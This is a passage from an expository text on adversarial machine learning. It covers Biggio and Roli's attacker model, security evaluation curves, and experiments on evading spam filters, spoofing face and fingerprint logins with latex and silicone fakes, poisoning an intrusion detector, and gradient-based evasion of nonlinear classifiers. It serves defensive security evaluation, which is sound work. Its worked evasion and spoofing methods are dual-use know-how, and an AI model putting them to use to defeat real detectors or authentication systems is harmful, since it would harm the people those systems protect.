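The 2018 version in *Wild Patterns* has the same three parts, but Biggio and Roli reorganised each of them. Capability now consists of the attacker's influence and the set Φ, and no longer has a separate entry for class proportions.

The goal gained a third element, error specificity, which matters when a classifier has more than two classes. An error-generic attacker accepts any wrong label, while an error-specific attacker wants a particular one. Suppose a robot's vision system sees a bottle of detergent and scores "detergent" 5, "cup" 4 and "hair sprayer" 1. An error-generic attacker maximises the highest wrong score minus the correct one, which starts at 4 − 5 = −1, and will probably end up with "cup". An error-specific attacker who wants "hair sprayer" maximises that label's score minus the highest of the others. This difference starts at 1 − 5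 = −4, so the attacker has to raise it more to succeed.

Knowledge became a tuple, which is an ordered list: θ = (D, X, f, w). The letters stand for the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Feedback from queries is no longer a separate item, and appears instead as a means by which the attacker can improve their estimates of the other four. Biggio and Roli put a hat on a letter, as in D̂, when the attacker has only a substitute for the real thing. This gives four standard cases:

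| Case | Data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge ("white-box") | known | known | known | known |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data | substitute | known | known | substitute |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate learner | substitute | known | substitute | substitute |
| Zero knowledge ("black-box") | substitute | substitute | substitute | substitute |

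In the surrogate-data case, the attacker collects data from a similar source, perhaps labels them by querying the real classifier, and trains a surrogate classifier with the same algorithm. In the surrogate-learner case, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm and has to pick one. Biggio and Roli also use the term "surrogate learner" when the attacker knows the algorithm but finds it too difficult to optimise against. The attacker then crafts the examples on an easier classifier and tries them on the real one.

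### Why a black-box attacker still knows something

The last row of the table contains substitutes instead of blanks. Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker always knows at least what the classifier is for, and can infer a good deal from that. They were replying to several papers that claimed an attacker could fool a classifier with no substantial knowledge of its features, algorithm or training data, by sending queries and reading the answers.

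An attacker who knows the task can guess the kind of training data. For example, a network that tells animal species apart must have been trained on pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes will affect the features. Some malware detectors run a program and record its behaviour, so adding code that never runs has no effect on them. An attacker who made only such changes would learn nothing from the queries, because the output would never change. With images, the attacker already knows that the inputs are pixels.

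The argument is convincing about kinds of data and features, although it leaves open how much such general knowledge helps an attacker. It gives designers a reason not to assume that a "black-box" attacker knows nothing. It also makes "zero knowledge" an odd name for the case, since on this argument the attacker always knows something.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

In the taxonomy that the Cagliari group took from Barreno and colleagues, a targeted attack aims at particular examples, such as one customer's email. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used the word differently in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). In their "targeted misclassification", the attacker produces inputs that the network assigns to one chosen class. They called forcing a specific input into a specific class "source/target misclassification".

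Other researchers then shortened the terms. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and Wagner use "targeted" for what some papers call a source-target attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also uses the short form, counting an untargeted attack as successful if the classifier assigns any label other than the true one, and a targeted attack as successful only if it assigns the label the attacker chose.

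Work on spam filters gave no reason to distinguish the two meanings of "targeted", because a classifier with two classes has only one wrong answer. The distinction matters when there are many classes. An attempt to get any wrong label for one particular photograph is targeted in the older sense, which refers to the choice of sample, but untargeted in the newer sense, which refers to the choice of wrong label. Biggio and Roli rejected the newer usage in a footnote and introduced "error-specific" and "error-generic" to avoid the confusion.

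### Example: a filter for fake product reviews

Suppose an online shop wants to test a classifier that blocks fake reviews before they appear, and the likely attacker is an agency that sells five-star reviews.

The agency's goal is an integrity violation. The attack is indiscriminate because the agency has many customers and doesn't care which of its reviews get through. Its objective is to maximise the fraction of its reviews that the shop publishes. Error specificity is irrelevant because there are only two classes.

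The agency does not know the algorithm or the parameters. But it can copy thousands of published reviews from the website and add its own fakes, which gives it a labelled set of surrogate data. It also gets feedback, since anyone can check whether a review has appeared. If the designer assumes that the agency can guess the features, this is the limited-knowledge case with a surrogate learner.

As for capability, the agency controls all of its own reviews but none of the honest ones. It can raise the share of fakes among incoming reviews by posting more. It can change the wording freely as long as the review still praises the product, but lowering the star rating would defeat its purpose. If the shop retrains its classifier on the reviews it has published, every fake that gets through also becomes a poisoned training example.

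Suppose the classifier is linear and blocks a review that scores zero or more. It adds 2 points if the account is new, 1.5 if the reviewer has not bought the product, 1 if the text contains "amazing", and 1 if another review of the product arrived within the hour. It subtracts 0.5 if the text mentions a drawback, and the bias is −2.5. A careless fake review that has all four warning signs and mentions no drawback scores 3.

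As a first test, the designer can assume that the agency has perfect knowledge and can change any feature. Using an old account and buying the product are then enough to get the review past the filter, because they lower its score to −0.5. If the agency can afford neither, it can only drop "amazing", space out its reviews and mention a drawback. The score is then 0.5, and the shop still blocks the review. The filter's security therefore depends on old accounts and purchases being expensive. The designer should find out what they cost before relying on the second result, and should then repeat the test with a surrogate classifier to see how much the agency loses by not knowing the weights.

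If the attacker had a different goal, the designer would need a different test. For example, a seller might want the shop to block honest praise of a competitor, which is a targeted availability violation. The designer would then have to examine poisoning attacks that make honest reviews look fake.

### The objection from game theory

The framework finds the best attack on one fixed version of a classifier, but in practice both sides adapt. If the shop responds by giving more weight to the wording, the agency's best attack changes, and a designer who had expected this might have chosen another response. Repeating the simulation after each change partly solves the problem, but the process is not guaranteed to converge.

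Game theory models mutual adaptation directly, giving each player a set of moves and a payoff for every outcome. Researchers first studied zero-sum games, in which the attacker gains exactly what the designer loses, with moves such as adding, deleting or rescaling features. Later work used Nash games, where each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and Stackelberg games, where one side moves first and the other responds. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer were among those who worked out when such a game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. A designer who trains the classifier at this equilibrium has taken the attacker's response into account.

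Biggio and Roli find this approach promising but doubt that its attackers resemble real ones. The results about equilibria assume that each player knows everything about the opponent and the game, although later models relax this with randomised players or uncertainty about the other side's strategy. They write that attacking a classifier is "not a (board) game with well-defined rules", and that real attackers may pursue something other than the payoff in the model. For example, when the filter blocks an honest review, the shop loses something but the fake-review agency gains nothing, so the game is not zero-sum. With many features, it may also take too much computation to generate enough attack examples to represent what the attacker could do.

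Part of this reply also applies to the Cagliari framework, since a designer using it has to guess the attacker's objective too. But the framework depends on fewer guesses, because it doesn't require the attacker to know the designer's payoffs, and the designer can test several different attackers and report a separate result for each. The framework is probably the safer choice when the designer is unsure what the attacker wants. An equilibrium model is more useful when both sides' payoffs are well understood and each can observe how the other responds.

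### The three dimensions in official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still uses all three dimensions in its voluntary guidance. In the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which the attack occurs. They do the same for generative systems such as chatbots, but add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on a system's output.

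Vassilev and colleagues differ from the Cagliari version in some details. They count the ability to query a model as a capability, whereas the 2014 framework listed feedback from queries under knowledge. They describe black-box attackers as having minimal and "sometimes no knowledge at all" of the system, a description Biggio and Roli had argued against. They also use "targeted" in both senses. A targeted poisoning attack aims at a few particular examples, while a targeted evasion attack aims at a class the attacker has chosen.

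## Building test sets from simulated attacks, and what three evaluations found

After modeling the attacker and working out the best attack, the designer needs to measure how much damage it does. This requires data containing the attack, which usually don't exist before deployment, so Biggio and colleagues create them by altering data the designer has already collected. In their procedure, the designer describes the attacked data as a set of probabilities, draws training and test sets from those probabilities, and measures the classifier's performance in the usual way.

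### The data model

The designer starts with a collection of labelled samples, each legitimate (L) or malicious (M). Y stands for a sample's class and X for its list of features. In standard theory, two distributions describe the collection: p(Y), the share of each class, and p(X|Y), the probability of each combination of features within a class.

An attack can alter either one, and it can alter the training data without touching the test data, or the reverse. Biggio and colleagues therefore keep separate distributions for training and testing. They also add a third variable, A, which is true (T) if the attacker has manipulated the sample and false (F) otherwise:

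p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) · p(A|Y) · p(X|Y, A)

- p(Y) is the share of each class, as before. It changes if, for example, the attacker injects extra malicious samples into the training data.
- p(A|Y) is the share of each class that the attacker manipulates. For a spammer who can alter only their own emails, p(A=T|L) is zero.
- p(X|Y, A) gives the features. Untouched samples follow the distribution of the collected data, and manipulated samples follow whatever distribution the attack produces.

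The stationarity assumption still holds for every part of the data that the attack does not affect, so the designer only has to specify what the attacker changes.

The designer often cannot derive a formula for the features of manipulated samples, and instead applies the attack to real malicious samples and uses the resulting collection. The designer can use any method of producing fakes, including the ad hoc ones from earlier studies. For example, the program that the Cagliari group wrote in 2007 to obscure the text in spam images could produce such a collection.

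Biggio and colleagues also describe two extensions. If attackers can manipulate samples in several ways, such as faking a face and faking a fingerprint, the model uses a separate variable A for each. If legitimate data drift over time, the designer can let the distribution of untouched samples depend on the date.

### Drawing the samples

The designer first splits the collected data into a training part and a test part, as in cross-validation or bootstrapping. If the attack affects only the test data, the training part stays as it is. The designer then builds the attacked set with a short algorithm that takes the number n of samples wanted, the distributions p(Y) and p(A|Y), and a source of feature vectors for each combination of class and manipulation.

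1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 n times.
3. Draw a class y from p(Y).
4. Draw a value a, true or false, from p(A|Y=y).
5. Draw a feature vector x for that combination of y and a. If there is a formula for the distribution, sample from it. Otherwise pick a stored sample at random, and leave it in the store so that it can come up again.
6. Add the pair (x, y) to S.
7. After n rounds, leave the loop.
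8. Return S.

Suppose the designer wants 1,000 test emails, 60% of them spam, and assumes that spammers have manipulated half of the spam and none of the legitimate mail.

| Group | Probability | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, untouched | 0.4 × 1 | 400 |
| Spam, untouched | 0.6 × 0.5 | 300 |
| Spam, manipulated | 0.6 × 0.5 | 300 |

Because the draws are random, the number of legitimate emails will vary between runs, usually staying within about 30 of 400. The set may also contain repeats. If the designer has only 200 different manipulated emails, some must appear more than once among the 300 attack samples.

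The algorithm needs a change for some poisoning attacks because the designer cannot draw their attack samples independently. In Kloft and Laskov's attack on a centroid detector, for example, the best next point depends on where the earlier points have moved the centroid. Biggio and colleagues suggest drawing all the classes and values of A first, then the untouched feature vectors, and finally the attack samples one at a time.

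The designer trains the classifier on one set, tests it on the other, and averages the results if there are several pairs. With a mixed test set like the one above, the overall detection rate can be misleading. A filter that catches 99% of the untouched spam and 20% of the manipulated spam has an overall rate of 59.5%, which is far from its rate on either kind.

The three experiments in the framework paper avoid this problem by manipulating either all of the malicious samples in a set or none:

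| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint login | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Indiscriminate evasion | Targeted evasion | Indiscriminate poisoning |
| Malicious share of training data | As collected | As collected | 0% to 50% |
| Malicious training samples manipulated | None | None | All |
| Malicious test samples manipulated | All | All | None |
| How the attack changes the features | Adds or disguises words | Replaces one matching score | Copies the features of intrusions |

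These settings are so simple that a designer could have built the same test sets without the data model. The model is more useful when only some attackers adapt, or when an attack affects training and test data at once, but none of the three experiments covers either case.

### Security evaluation curves

The designer repeats the evaluation at increasing attack strengths and plots the results as a security evaluation curve. The horizontal axis might be the number of words a spammer changes in each email, or the share of the training data an attacker injected. At strength zero, the result matches that of an ordinary test.

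A more robust classifier has a curve that falls more slowly. Biggio and Roli interpret a complete curve as a kind of assurance that if the attacker changes the input by no more than ε, performance should not drop by more than a corresponding δ.

The choice between two classifiers is easy if one curve is higher at every strength. If the curves cross, it depends on what attackers will do. Take two imaginary filters with these detection rates:

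| Words changed per email | Filter P | Filter Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 30% | 80% |

Filter P is better on untouched spam, but filter Q overtakes it before the second changed word. A designer who expects every spammer to adapt should choose Q. If only some do, the designer can use the data model to find the break-even point. Suppose that a fraction s of the spam has ten changed words and the rest has none. P then catches 99 − 69s percent and Q catches 96 − 16s percent, so P is better when s is below about 6%. The designer should be wary of relying on s staying that low, because other spammers are likely to copy a trick that works.

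Curves often crossed when researchers tested image classifiers. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) compares five classifiers of small photographs. Their curves cross several times, and three tests, each at a single attack strength, rank them differently. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) examined rankings based on AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that testers usually run at one fixed strength. When they varied the strength, 17 defences on the CIFAR-10 image collection moved by at least five places under one way of measuring the change to an image. The team includes Biggio, Fumera and Roli, who still argue for complete curves more than a decade after the framework paper.

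Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to rank classifiers whose curves cross. At each attack strength, they find the best result among the compared models, then rank each model by its total shortfall from these best results. This removes the need to pick a strength, but it gives weight to strengths that a particular attacker may never use. A designer who knows roughly how strong an attack attackers can mount is probably better off comparing the curves up to that strength.

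A curve also depends on how strong the simulated attack is. If the attacker misses a small change that would have fooled the classifier, the classifier appears more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high result may therefore mean a strong defence or just a weak attack, so researchers also use these curves to compare attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) treats the attack that leaves the smallest area under the curve as the most effective.

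The Cagliari group and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* use the term "attack strength" differently. The Cagliari group means the size of the change to the input. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots accuracy against the size of the change to an image, but it uses "attack strength" only for a second plot, where the term means the number of iterations or queries the attack uses.

### The best attack on a linear filter

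For a linear spam filter, the designer can compute the strongest word-changing attack exactly. Take a filter with four words in its vocabulary and a bias of −1:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| free | +3 |
| offer | +2 |
| meeting | −2.5 |
| regards | −1 |

As before, the filter blocks an email unless its score is below zero. A spam email that contains "free" and "offer" scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The spammer starts with the largest weight, ignoring the sign, and works down:

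| Changes | Action | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 | Blocked |
| 1 | Disguise "free" | 1 | Blocked |
| 2 | Add "meeting" | −1.5 | Delivered |
| 3 | Disguise "offer" | −3.5 | Delivered |
| 4 | Add "regards" | −4.5 | Delivered |

This order is optimal because each change lowers the score by the size of that word's weight, whatever else the spammer does. With two changes allowed, no other pair can lower the score by more than 3 + 2.5. Biggio and Roli trace the idea of changing the heaviest words first to spam-filter research from 2004 to 2006, which aimed to make few changes and keep the message readable.

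A designer can turn these calculations into a security evaluation curve. Suppose the test set has two more spam emails, one containing only "free" (score 2) and one containing only "offer" (score 1). Each gets through after one change. The filter catches all three emails with no changes, one of the three with one change, and none with two.

The method suits this filter particularly well because the spammer's best altered email is the same at every threshold. The spammer wants the lowest possible score even if the designer later lowers the threshold to make the filter stricter. The attack also needs very little computation, and the designer can simulate it on the feature vectors without rewriting any emails.

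### Eight spam filters

Biggio and colleagues used this attack to choose among eight spam filters. Four were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. The other four used logistic regression, which fits the weights so that the score reflects the probability that an email is spam. The four filters of each type used 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words as features.

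The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages. The researchers took the first 20,000 by date, trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the next 10,000. They assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the filter and could add or disguise any words, up to n_max in each spam email.

They measured performance over a range of thresholds. Lowering the threshold makes a filter catch more spam but also block more legitimate mail. For each false positive rate between 0 and 10%, the researchers took the share of spam that the filter caught, and they calculated the area under the resulting curve:

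AUC_10% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, for FP from 0 to 0.1

Here FP is the share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks, and TP is the share of spam that it catches. The measure ignores thresholds at which the filter blocks more than a tenth of legitimate mail, because users would not tolerate that. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and a filter that guesses at random scores 0.005.

The eight filters performed very similarly without an attack, so ordinary testing gave the designer no strong reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates. The logistic regression filter with 20,000 features clearly did best at every attack strength. Because it was also as accurate as the others on unaltered mail, Biggio and colleagues recommend it.

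The SVM with 20,000 features was less robust, so the number of features cannot be the whole explanation. One likely factor is how evenly a filter spreads its weight over the words. The group had already studied more even weighting as a defence.

Every filter's performance eventually fell to zero, meaning that all of the spam got through, after 30 to 50 changed words depending on the filter. Choosing the best filter therefore made a spammer change at most about 20 more words. That may be little extra work, since spammers were already padding image spam with unrelated text in 2005. Knowing which words to add is harder. The simulated attacker knew every weight, and a real one who had to guess would probably need to change more words.

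The experiment supports the general claim that ordinary testing can hide differences in security. It is weaker evidence about logistic regression and SVMs in general, because it used one collection of emails from one period.

### Logging in with a face and a fingerprint

The second experiment tests the common belief that biometric systems combining two traits, here face and fingerprint, are harder to deceive than those using one, because an impostor would have to fake both. Presenting a fake trait to the sensor is called a spoofing attack.

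In the system that Biggio and colleagues examined, one program compares the user's face with a stored image and another compares the fingerprint. Each produces a matching score, which is higher the closer the match. The system then asks how much more likely this pair of scores would be for a genuine user than for an impostor. It assumes that the two scores are independent within each class, so it can multiply two ratios:

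likelihood ratio = [p(fingerprint score | genuine) / p(fingerprint score | impostor)] × [p(face score | genuine) / p(face score | impostor)]

The system accepts the user if the product of the two ratios reaches a threshold t, so one fake can be enough. Suppose t is 100, and an impostor's own finger and face give ratios of 0.01 and 0.02. The product is 0.0002, so the system rejects the impostor. A perfect copy of the real user's fingerprint might give a ratio of 20,000. With the same face ratio of 0.02, the product is 400, and the system accepts the impostor.

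The data were real matching scores for 517 users, published by NIST. Each user had one genuine score per trait and 516 impostor scores, one from comparison with each other user, for a total of 266,772 impostor samples. The researchers used 80% of the samples for training and 20% for testing.

In the biometric evaluation, the researchers simulated the attack by replacing one of the impostor's two scores with a score from the targeted user. They made no fake fingers or masks, and assumed that a fake would get exactly the same score as the real trait. The impostor knew whom to impersonate and which traits the system used, but nothing about the decision rule, which an impostor with a perfect copy does not need to know.

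The designer might choose a threshold at which, without spoofing, the system accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. At that threshold, the system accepted about 10% of impostors with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. It still accepted 90% of genuine users, because the attack does not affect them. Biggio and colleagues concluded that the system was no more secure than either of its parts if the designer considers the attack realistic.

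This experiment tests only two attack strengths, no fake and a perfect fake, so its results don't show what happens in between.

### Tests with real fakes

The perfect-copy assumption saves a great deal of work, but Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that it might be too pessimistic and were already testing it. *Robustness of multi-modal biometric verification systems under realistic spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the earlier findings held for realistic fakes. The larger follow-up, *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012), confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to fool the system, but found that the perfect-copy assumption can exaggerate the danger.

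Akhtar's doctoral thesis from the same group, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012), describes the procedure. To make the fake fingerprints, volunteers pressed a finger into a soft mould, which the researchers filled with silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. For the fake faces, they showed the camera a photograph of the user, either on a laptop screen or in print. Because the face and fingerprint collections came from different people, Akhtar paired them at random to create artificial users and averaged the results over 25 runs.

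The table shows how often the likelihood-ratio system accepted an impostor who faked one trait. The threshold was set so that the system accepts 0.1% of impostors who fake nothing.

| Fake trait | Real fakes accepted | Simulated perfect copies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Latex fingerprint | 56% | 92% |
| Silicone fingerprint | 10% | 94% |
| Face, photograph similar to the stored image | 0.14% | 0.17% |
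| Face, user's personal photographs | 0.08% | 0.13% |

The simulation greatly overestimated how well fake fingerprints would work, especially silicone ones. A cast introduces flaws and does not reproduce all the small ridge details that the matching program compares. But a physical latex fake raised the acceptance rate from 0.1% to 56%, so the warning about single fakes still holds. These fakes were probably better than most attackers could make, because the victims had cooperated.

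The assumption worked well for photographs that resembled the stored image, because showing a photograph on a screen or printing it adds no flaws that disturb the matching program. The assumption worked less well for personal photographs of the kind an attacker might find online, which often differed a lot from the stored image.

Akhtar's results also qualify the conclusion that a combined system is no more secure than its parts. When attacked with actual spoofs of both face and fingerprint, the combined systems did better than a system using either trait alone, but they still accepted far too many impostors for a security application.

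Assuming overly strong attacks can lead to a system that rejects more genuine users but is little more secure. Akhtar tested a version of the likelihood-ratio rule that other researchers had designed to resist perfect copies. In the silicone experiment, at the same 0.1% setting, it rejected 8.3% of genuine users on average, compared with 4.6% for the standard rule, and accepted fake fingerprints almost as often (9.6% compared with 10.0%). The rejection rate varied a lot between runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

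The group's eventual answer was to simulate imperfect fakes. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, observed that the scores of real fakes always lay between those of ordinary impostors and those of genuine users. They modelled a fake's score as a blend:

fake score = α · genuine score + (1 − α) · impostor score

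If the genuine score is 0.8, the impostor score is 0.2 and α is 0.25, the fake gets 0.35. At α = 1 the fake gets the genuine score, like the perfect copy in the earlier experiment, and at α = 0 it gets only the impostor score. α varies from fake to fake, and the designer chooses its average and spread to match a material or technique. Trying other averages and spreads gives an estimate of how unfamiliar fakes might perform.

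Akhtar's thesis had used a simpler version of this idea and called α the "attack strength". With it, a designer can draw a security evaluation curve for a biometric system without making any fakes. But someone has to make fakes first to find out which values of α are plausible.

### Poisoning an intrusion detector

In the third experiment, the attacker poisons a detector of unusual network traffic by inserting packets into its training data, which the designers assume to be normal traffic.

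The detector represents each packet by 256 numbers, which record how often each possible byte value occurs in its contents. The learning algorithm is a one-class SVM, which trains on a single class, here normal traffic. It judges a new packet by its similarity to packets in the training data, which it measures with a radial basis function, or RBF, kernel:

similarity(x, x′) = exp(−γ · ‖x − x′‖²)

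The designer has to choose γ (gamma), which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. For two packets with a squared distance of 10, the similarity is 0.90 if γ is 0.01, but less than 0.01 if γ is 0.5. A high γ therefore makes the detector recognise only close matches to packets it was trained on.

Biggio and colleagues had about 1.7 million legitimate packets that a web server received over five days in 2006, and 205 malicious packets from known intrusions. They trained on the first 20,000 legitimate packets from day one, and tested on the first 20,000 from day two and all 205 malicious packets.

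The simulated attacker injects packets with the same byte counts as later intrusions, so that the detector will learn to accept those intrusions. Shuffling the bytes of a malicious packet keeps the counts the same but makes the packet harmless, so it doesn't alert the designer while the detector is collecting training data. The researchers simulated this by copying the feature vectors of the malicious test samples into the training set, without building actual packets. They increased the poisoned share from zero to 50% and stopped there because they considered an attacker unlikely to control most of the training data.

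Without poisoning, a γ of 0.5 gave slightly better results than 0.01. When the attacker controlled only about 1% of the training data, performance with γ at 0.5 dropped suddenly and fell below that with 0.01. With γ at 0.01, performance hardly changed until the poisoned share exceeded 30%, and even then it declined very slightly.

The shape of the discriminant function explains the difference. With a high γ, the function has a separate peak around each training packet, including the poisoned ones, so an intrusion with the same features as a poisoned packet falls on a peak and passes as normal. With a low γ, each packet's influence spreads widely and the function is smoother, so a few poisoned packets have little effect on the score near them.

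A poisoned share of 1% is about 200 packets alongside the 20,000 legitimate ones. If the algorithm draws 200 samples at random from the 205 malicious packets, nearly two-thirds of the intrusions in the test set will have an exact copy in the training data, which makes the sudden drop less surprising. A share of 30% requires about 8,600 poisoned packets, which a designer is much more likely to notice.

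Biggio and colleagues advise the designer to choose 0.01 and accept slightly lower accuracy in normal use, unless it is unrealistic for an attacker to inject more than 1% of the training data. Although the curves cross, the choice is fairly clear, because the alternative is only slightly more accurate in normal use and much less accurate under stronger attacks.

The advice is sound for this attack, but the experiment does not show that the smoother detector is safe against poisoning in general. The attacker only copied the intrusions and did not look for the most damaging packets to inject. The researchers also compared only two values of γ, chosen because they contrasted clearly. A designer would want to test values in between, since one might keep most of both the accuracy and the robustness.

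### The limits the authors state

Biggio and colleagues name two limits of their framework. The first is that its results depend on the data, because the evaluation is empirical. The biometric experiments show how much the results can vary. A copied face got about 10% of impostors past the system in the framework paper, but only 0.17% past the one in Akhtar's photograph test. Both figures assume a perfect copy and a threshold that lets in one ordinary impostor in a thousand. The two systems used the same kind of decision rule but different matching programs and different people. In Akhtar's system the fingerprint program was much more accurate than the face program, so a good face score probably counted for little. A designer therefore has to repeat the test on the system in question rather than rely on a published figure.

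The second limitation is that the framework gives only high-level guidance on how to simulate an attack, because it has to fit every application. The designer must state which features an attacker can change and by how much, but has to work that out separately. For spam, this was simply a limit on how many words the attacker could change. For fingerprints, the researchers had to cast fake fingers in several materials and measure how each one scored.

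## Gradient-based evasion of nonlinear classifiers

A spammer who knows the weights of a linear filter can find the best attack by ranking words. A nonlinear classifier has no fixed weight for each feature, and Biggio and Roli recall a growing belief around 2010 that such classifiers might be harder to evade. In 2013, the Cagliari and Tübingen researchers published an attack that works on both kinds. It follows the slope of the discriminant function downhill until the classifier labels a malicious sample as legitimate.

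### The detector that seemed immune

Earlier the same year, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) had reported strong evidence for the belief in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. Each feature of their detector is 1 if a PDF file contains a certain structural element and 0 otherwise. The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM) with the RBF kernel, so it scores a file by its similarity to files in the training data.

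To test how easily the detector could be evaded, they assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge who could add content to a malicious file but not remove any. Their first attack was the usual one for linear classifiers, which adds the features with the most negative weights. The altered file fooled a linear SVM but not the RBF SVM.

Next they picked the legitimate file that the classifier labelled most confidently and copied all of its features into each of 5,000 malicious test files. The RBF classifier missed only 30 of the malicious files, up from 28. (The paper reports this increase as 0.025%, but 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%.) The same attack cut the accuracy of a linear SVM to about 50%.

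Šrndić and Laskov had no mathematical explanation, but concluded that the robustness "must be rooted in its nonlinear transformation". They guessed that this transformation hides the features that matter to the classifier and is hard for an attacker to invert. They also suggested that classifiers that are easier to interpret are easier to evade.

The failure of the first attack is weak evidence for this, because ranking features only works if each feature has the same effect everywhere. Take a toy RBF classifier with one feature x and two training samples, a malicious one at 0 and a legitimate one at 3. With γ = 1 and a bias of 0.1, its score is

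g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 3)²) + 0.1

| x | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | Malicious |
| 2 | −0.25 | Legitimate |
| 3 | −0.90 | Legitimate |
| 4 | −0.27 | Legitimate |
| 5 | 0.08 | Malicious |

An attacker who starts at 1 gains by raising x to 3 but loses by raising it further. In a linear classifier, each increase would change the score by the same amount, so the attacker could rank the features once and change them in that order.

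Biggio and Roli make this objection in general terms, arguing that if a classifier withstands an attack not aimed at it, the designer learns nothing about how it would withstand a stronger one. They recommend testing all systems under the same worst-case assumptions.

The copying attack does not depend on linearity, so its failure would have been better evidence if the experiment had been sound. *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, a doctoral thesis (Šrndić, 2017), reports that a mistake in the code made the program copy the most legitimate-looking file from the malicious set instead of the legitimate set. The altered files therefore imitated malware, and the detector correctly flagged them. When Šrndić corrected the mistake and repeated the experiment, accuracy fell to 50%. If that figure covers the whole test set, half of which was legitimate, nearly every malicious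 file got through.

Biggio and Roli's explanation that the attack was too simple to fool a nonlinear classifier fits the first attack but not the second. Copying a legitimate file was enough, and that requires knowing nothing about the discriminant function except its scores. Šrndić believes other researchers would soon have found the mistake if the code had been public.

### Minimising the score within a budget

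In September 2013 nobody had reported the mistake, and the apparent robustness of nonlinear classifiers still needed testing. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) tested it in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, using an attack designed for the purpose. They presented the paper at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, and Šrndić and Laskov were among its eight authors.

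The attacker starts with a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the altered version x* with the lowest score:

x* = arg min g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d is the distance between two samples, and d_max is the attack strength. This is the general attack formula with a negative score as the objective and a limit on distance as the capability.

The designer chooses the distance to reflect how much effort a change takes the attacker. For images, the choice also affects how the altered image looks. Biggio and Roli explain that limiting the sum of all pixel changes tends to produce large changes in a few pixels, like grains of salt and pepper. Limiting the Euclidean distance, which squares each change before adding, spreads small changes over the whole image and looks more like a slight blur.

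Earlier work on evasion looked for samples that barely cross the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues rejected this goal because the designer could defeat such an attack by adjusting the threshold slightly. In the toy example, an attacker who starts at x = 1 crosses the boundary at about 1.66. A minimum-distance attack might stop at 1.7, where the score is −0.03, but an attacker allowed to change x by up to 1.5 can reach 2.5, where the score is −0.68. If the designer lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.1, the detector catches the sample at 1.7 but still misses the one at 2.5.

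As with the toy spam filter, the margin also helps an attacker with imperfect knowledge, such as one who relies on a surrogate classifier. In the teaching slides *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, Biggio (2022) gives this as part of the original reason for choosing maximum-confidence attacks.

If an attacker knows a classifier perfectly and the classifier never changes, a sample that barely crosses the decision boundary evades it as well as one misclassified with high confidence. A minimum-distance attack also measures more directly how small a change can alter the label. Biggio and Roli accept such attacks as a measure of sensitivity, but they prefer maximum-confidence attacks for evaluating security because they think it more reasonable to assume that an attacker will use the whole modification budget.

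### Following the slope

To lower the score, the attacker needs to know which features to change and in which direction. The gradient of g, written ∇g, gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature increases. A small step in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the score fastest.

With the gradient, the attacker also does not have to invert the nonlinear transformation, which was argued to be hard. The gradient shows which features matter most at any point, and the attacker can recalculate it after each step. Biggio and colleagues took the idea from Golland's earlier work on kernel classifiers and wrote out the gradient for several types of classifier.

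The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. It is the same at every point, so one ranking of the words is enough.

**Support vector machines.** The score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training samples:

g(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b

The label y_i is +1 for a malicious training sample and −1 for a legitimate one, α_i is the importance that training gave to the sample, and b is the bias. The gradient is the same sum with each similarity replaced by its own gradient. For the RBF kernel, that is

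∇k(x, x_i) = −2γ · exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) · (x − x_i)

Each malicious training sample therefore pushes the attack sample away, and each legitimate one pulls it closer. Both effects fade quickly at long distances.

**Neural networks with one hidden layer.** Each hidden unit k adds up the inputs with weights v_kj and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The network then combines the results δ_k with weights w_k and applies a second sigmoid. Its slope for feature j is

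∂g/∂x_j = g(1 − g) · Σ w_k · δ_k(1 − δ_k) · v_kj

The output of this network lies between 0 and 1, so a natural threshold is 0.5 instead of zero.

The attack itself is a loop:

1. Start at the original sample x⁰.
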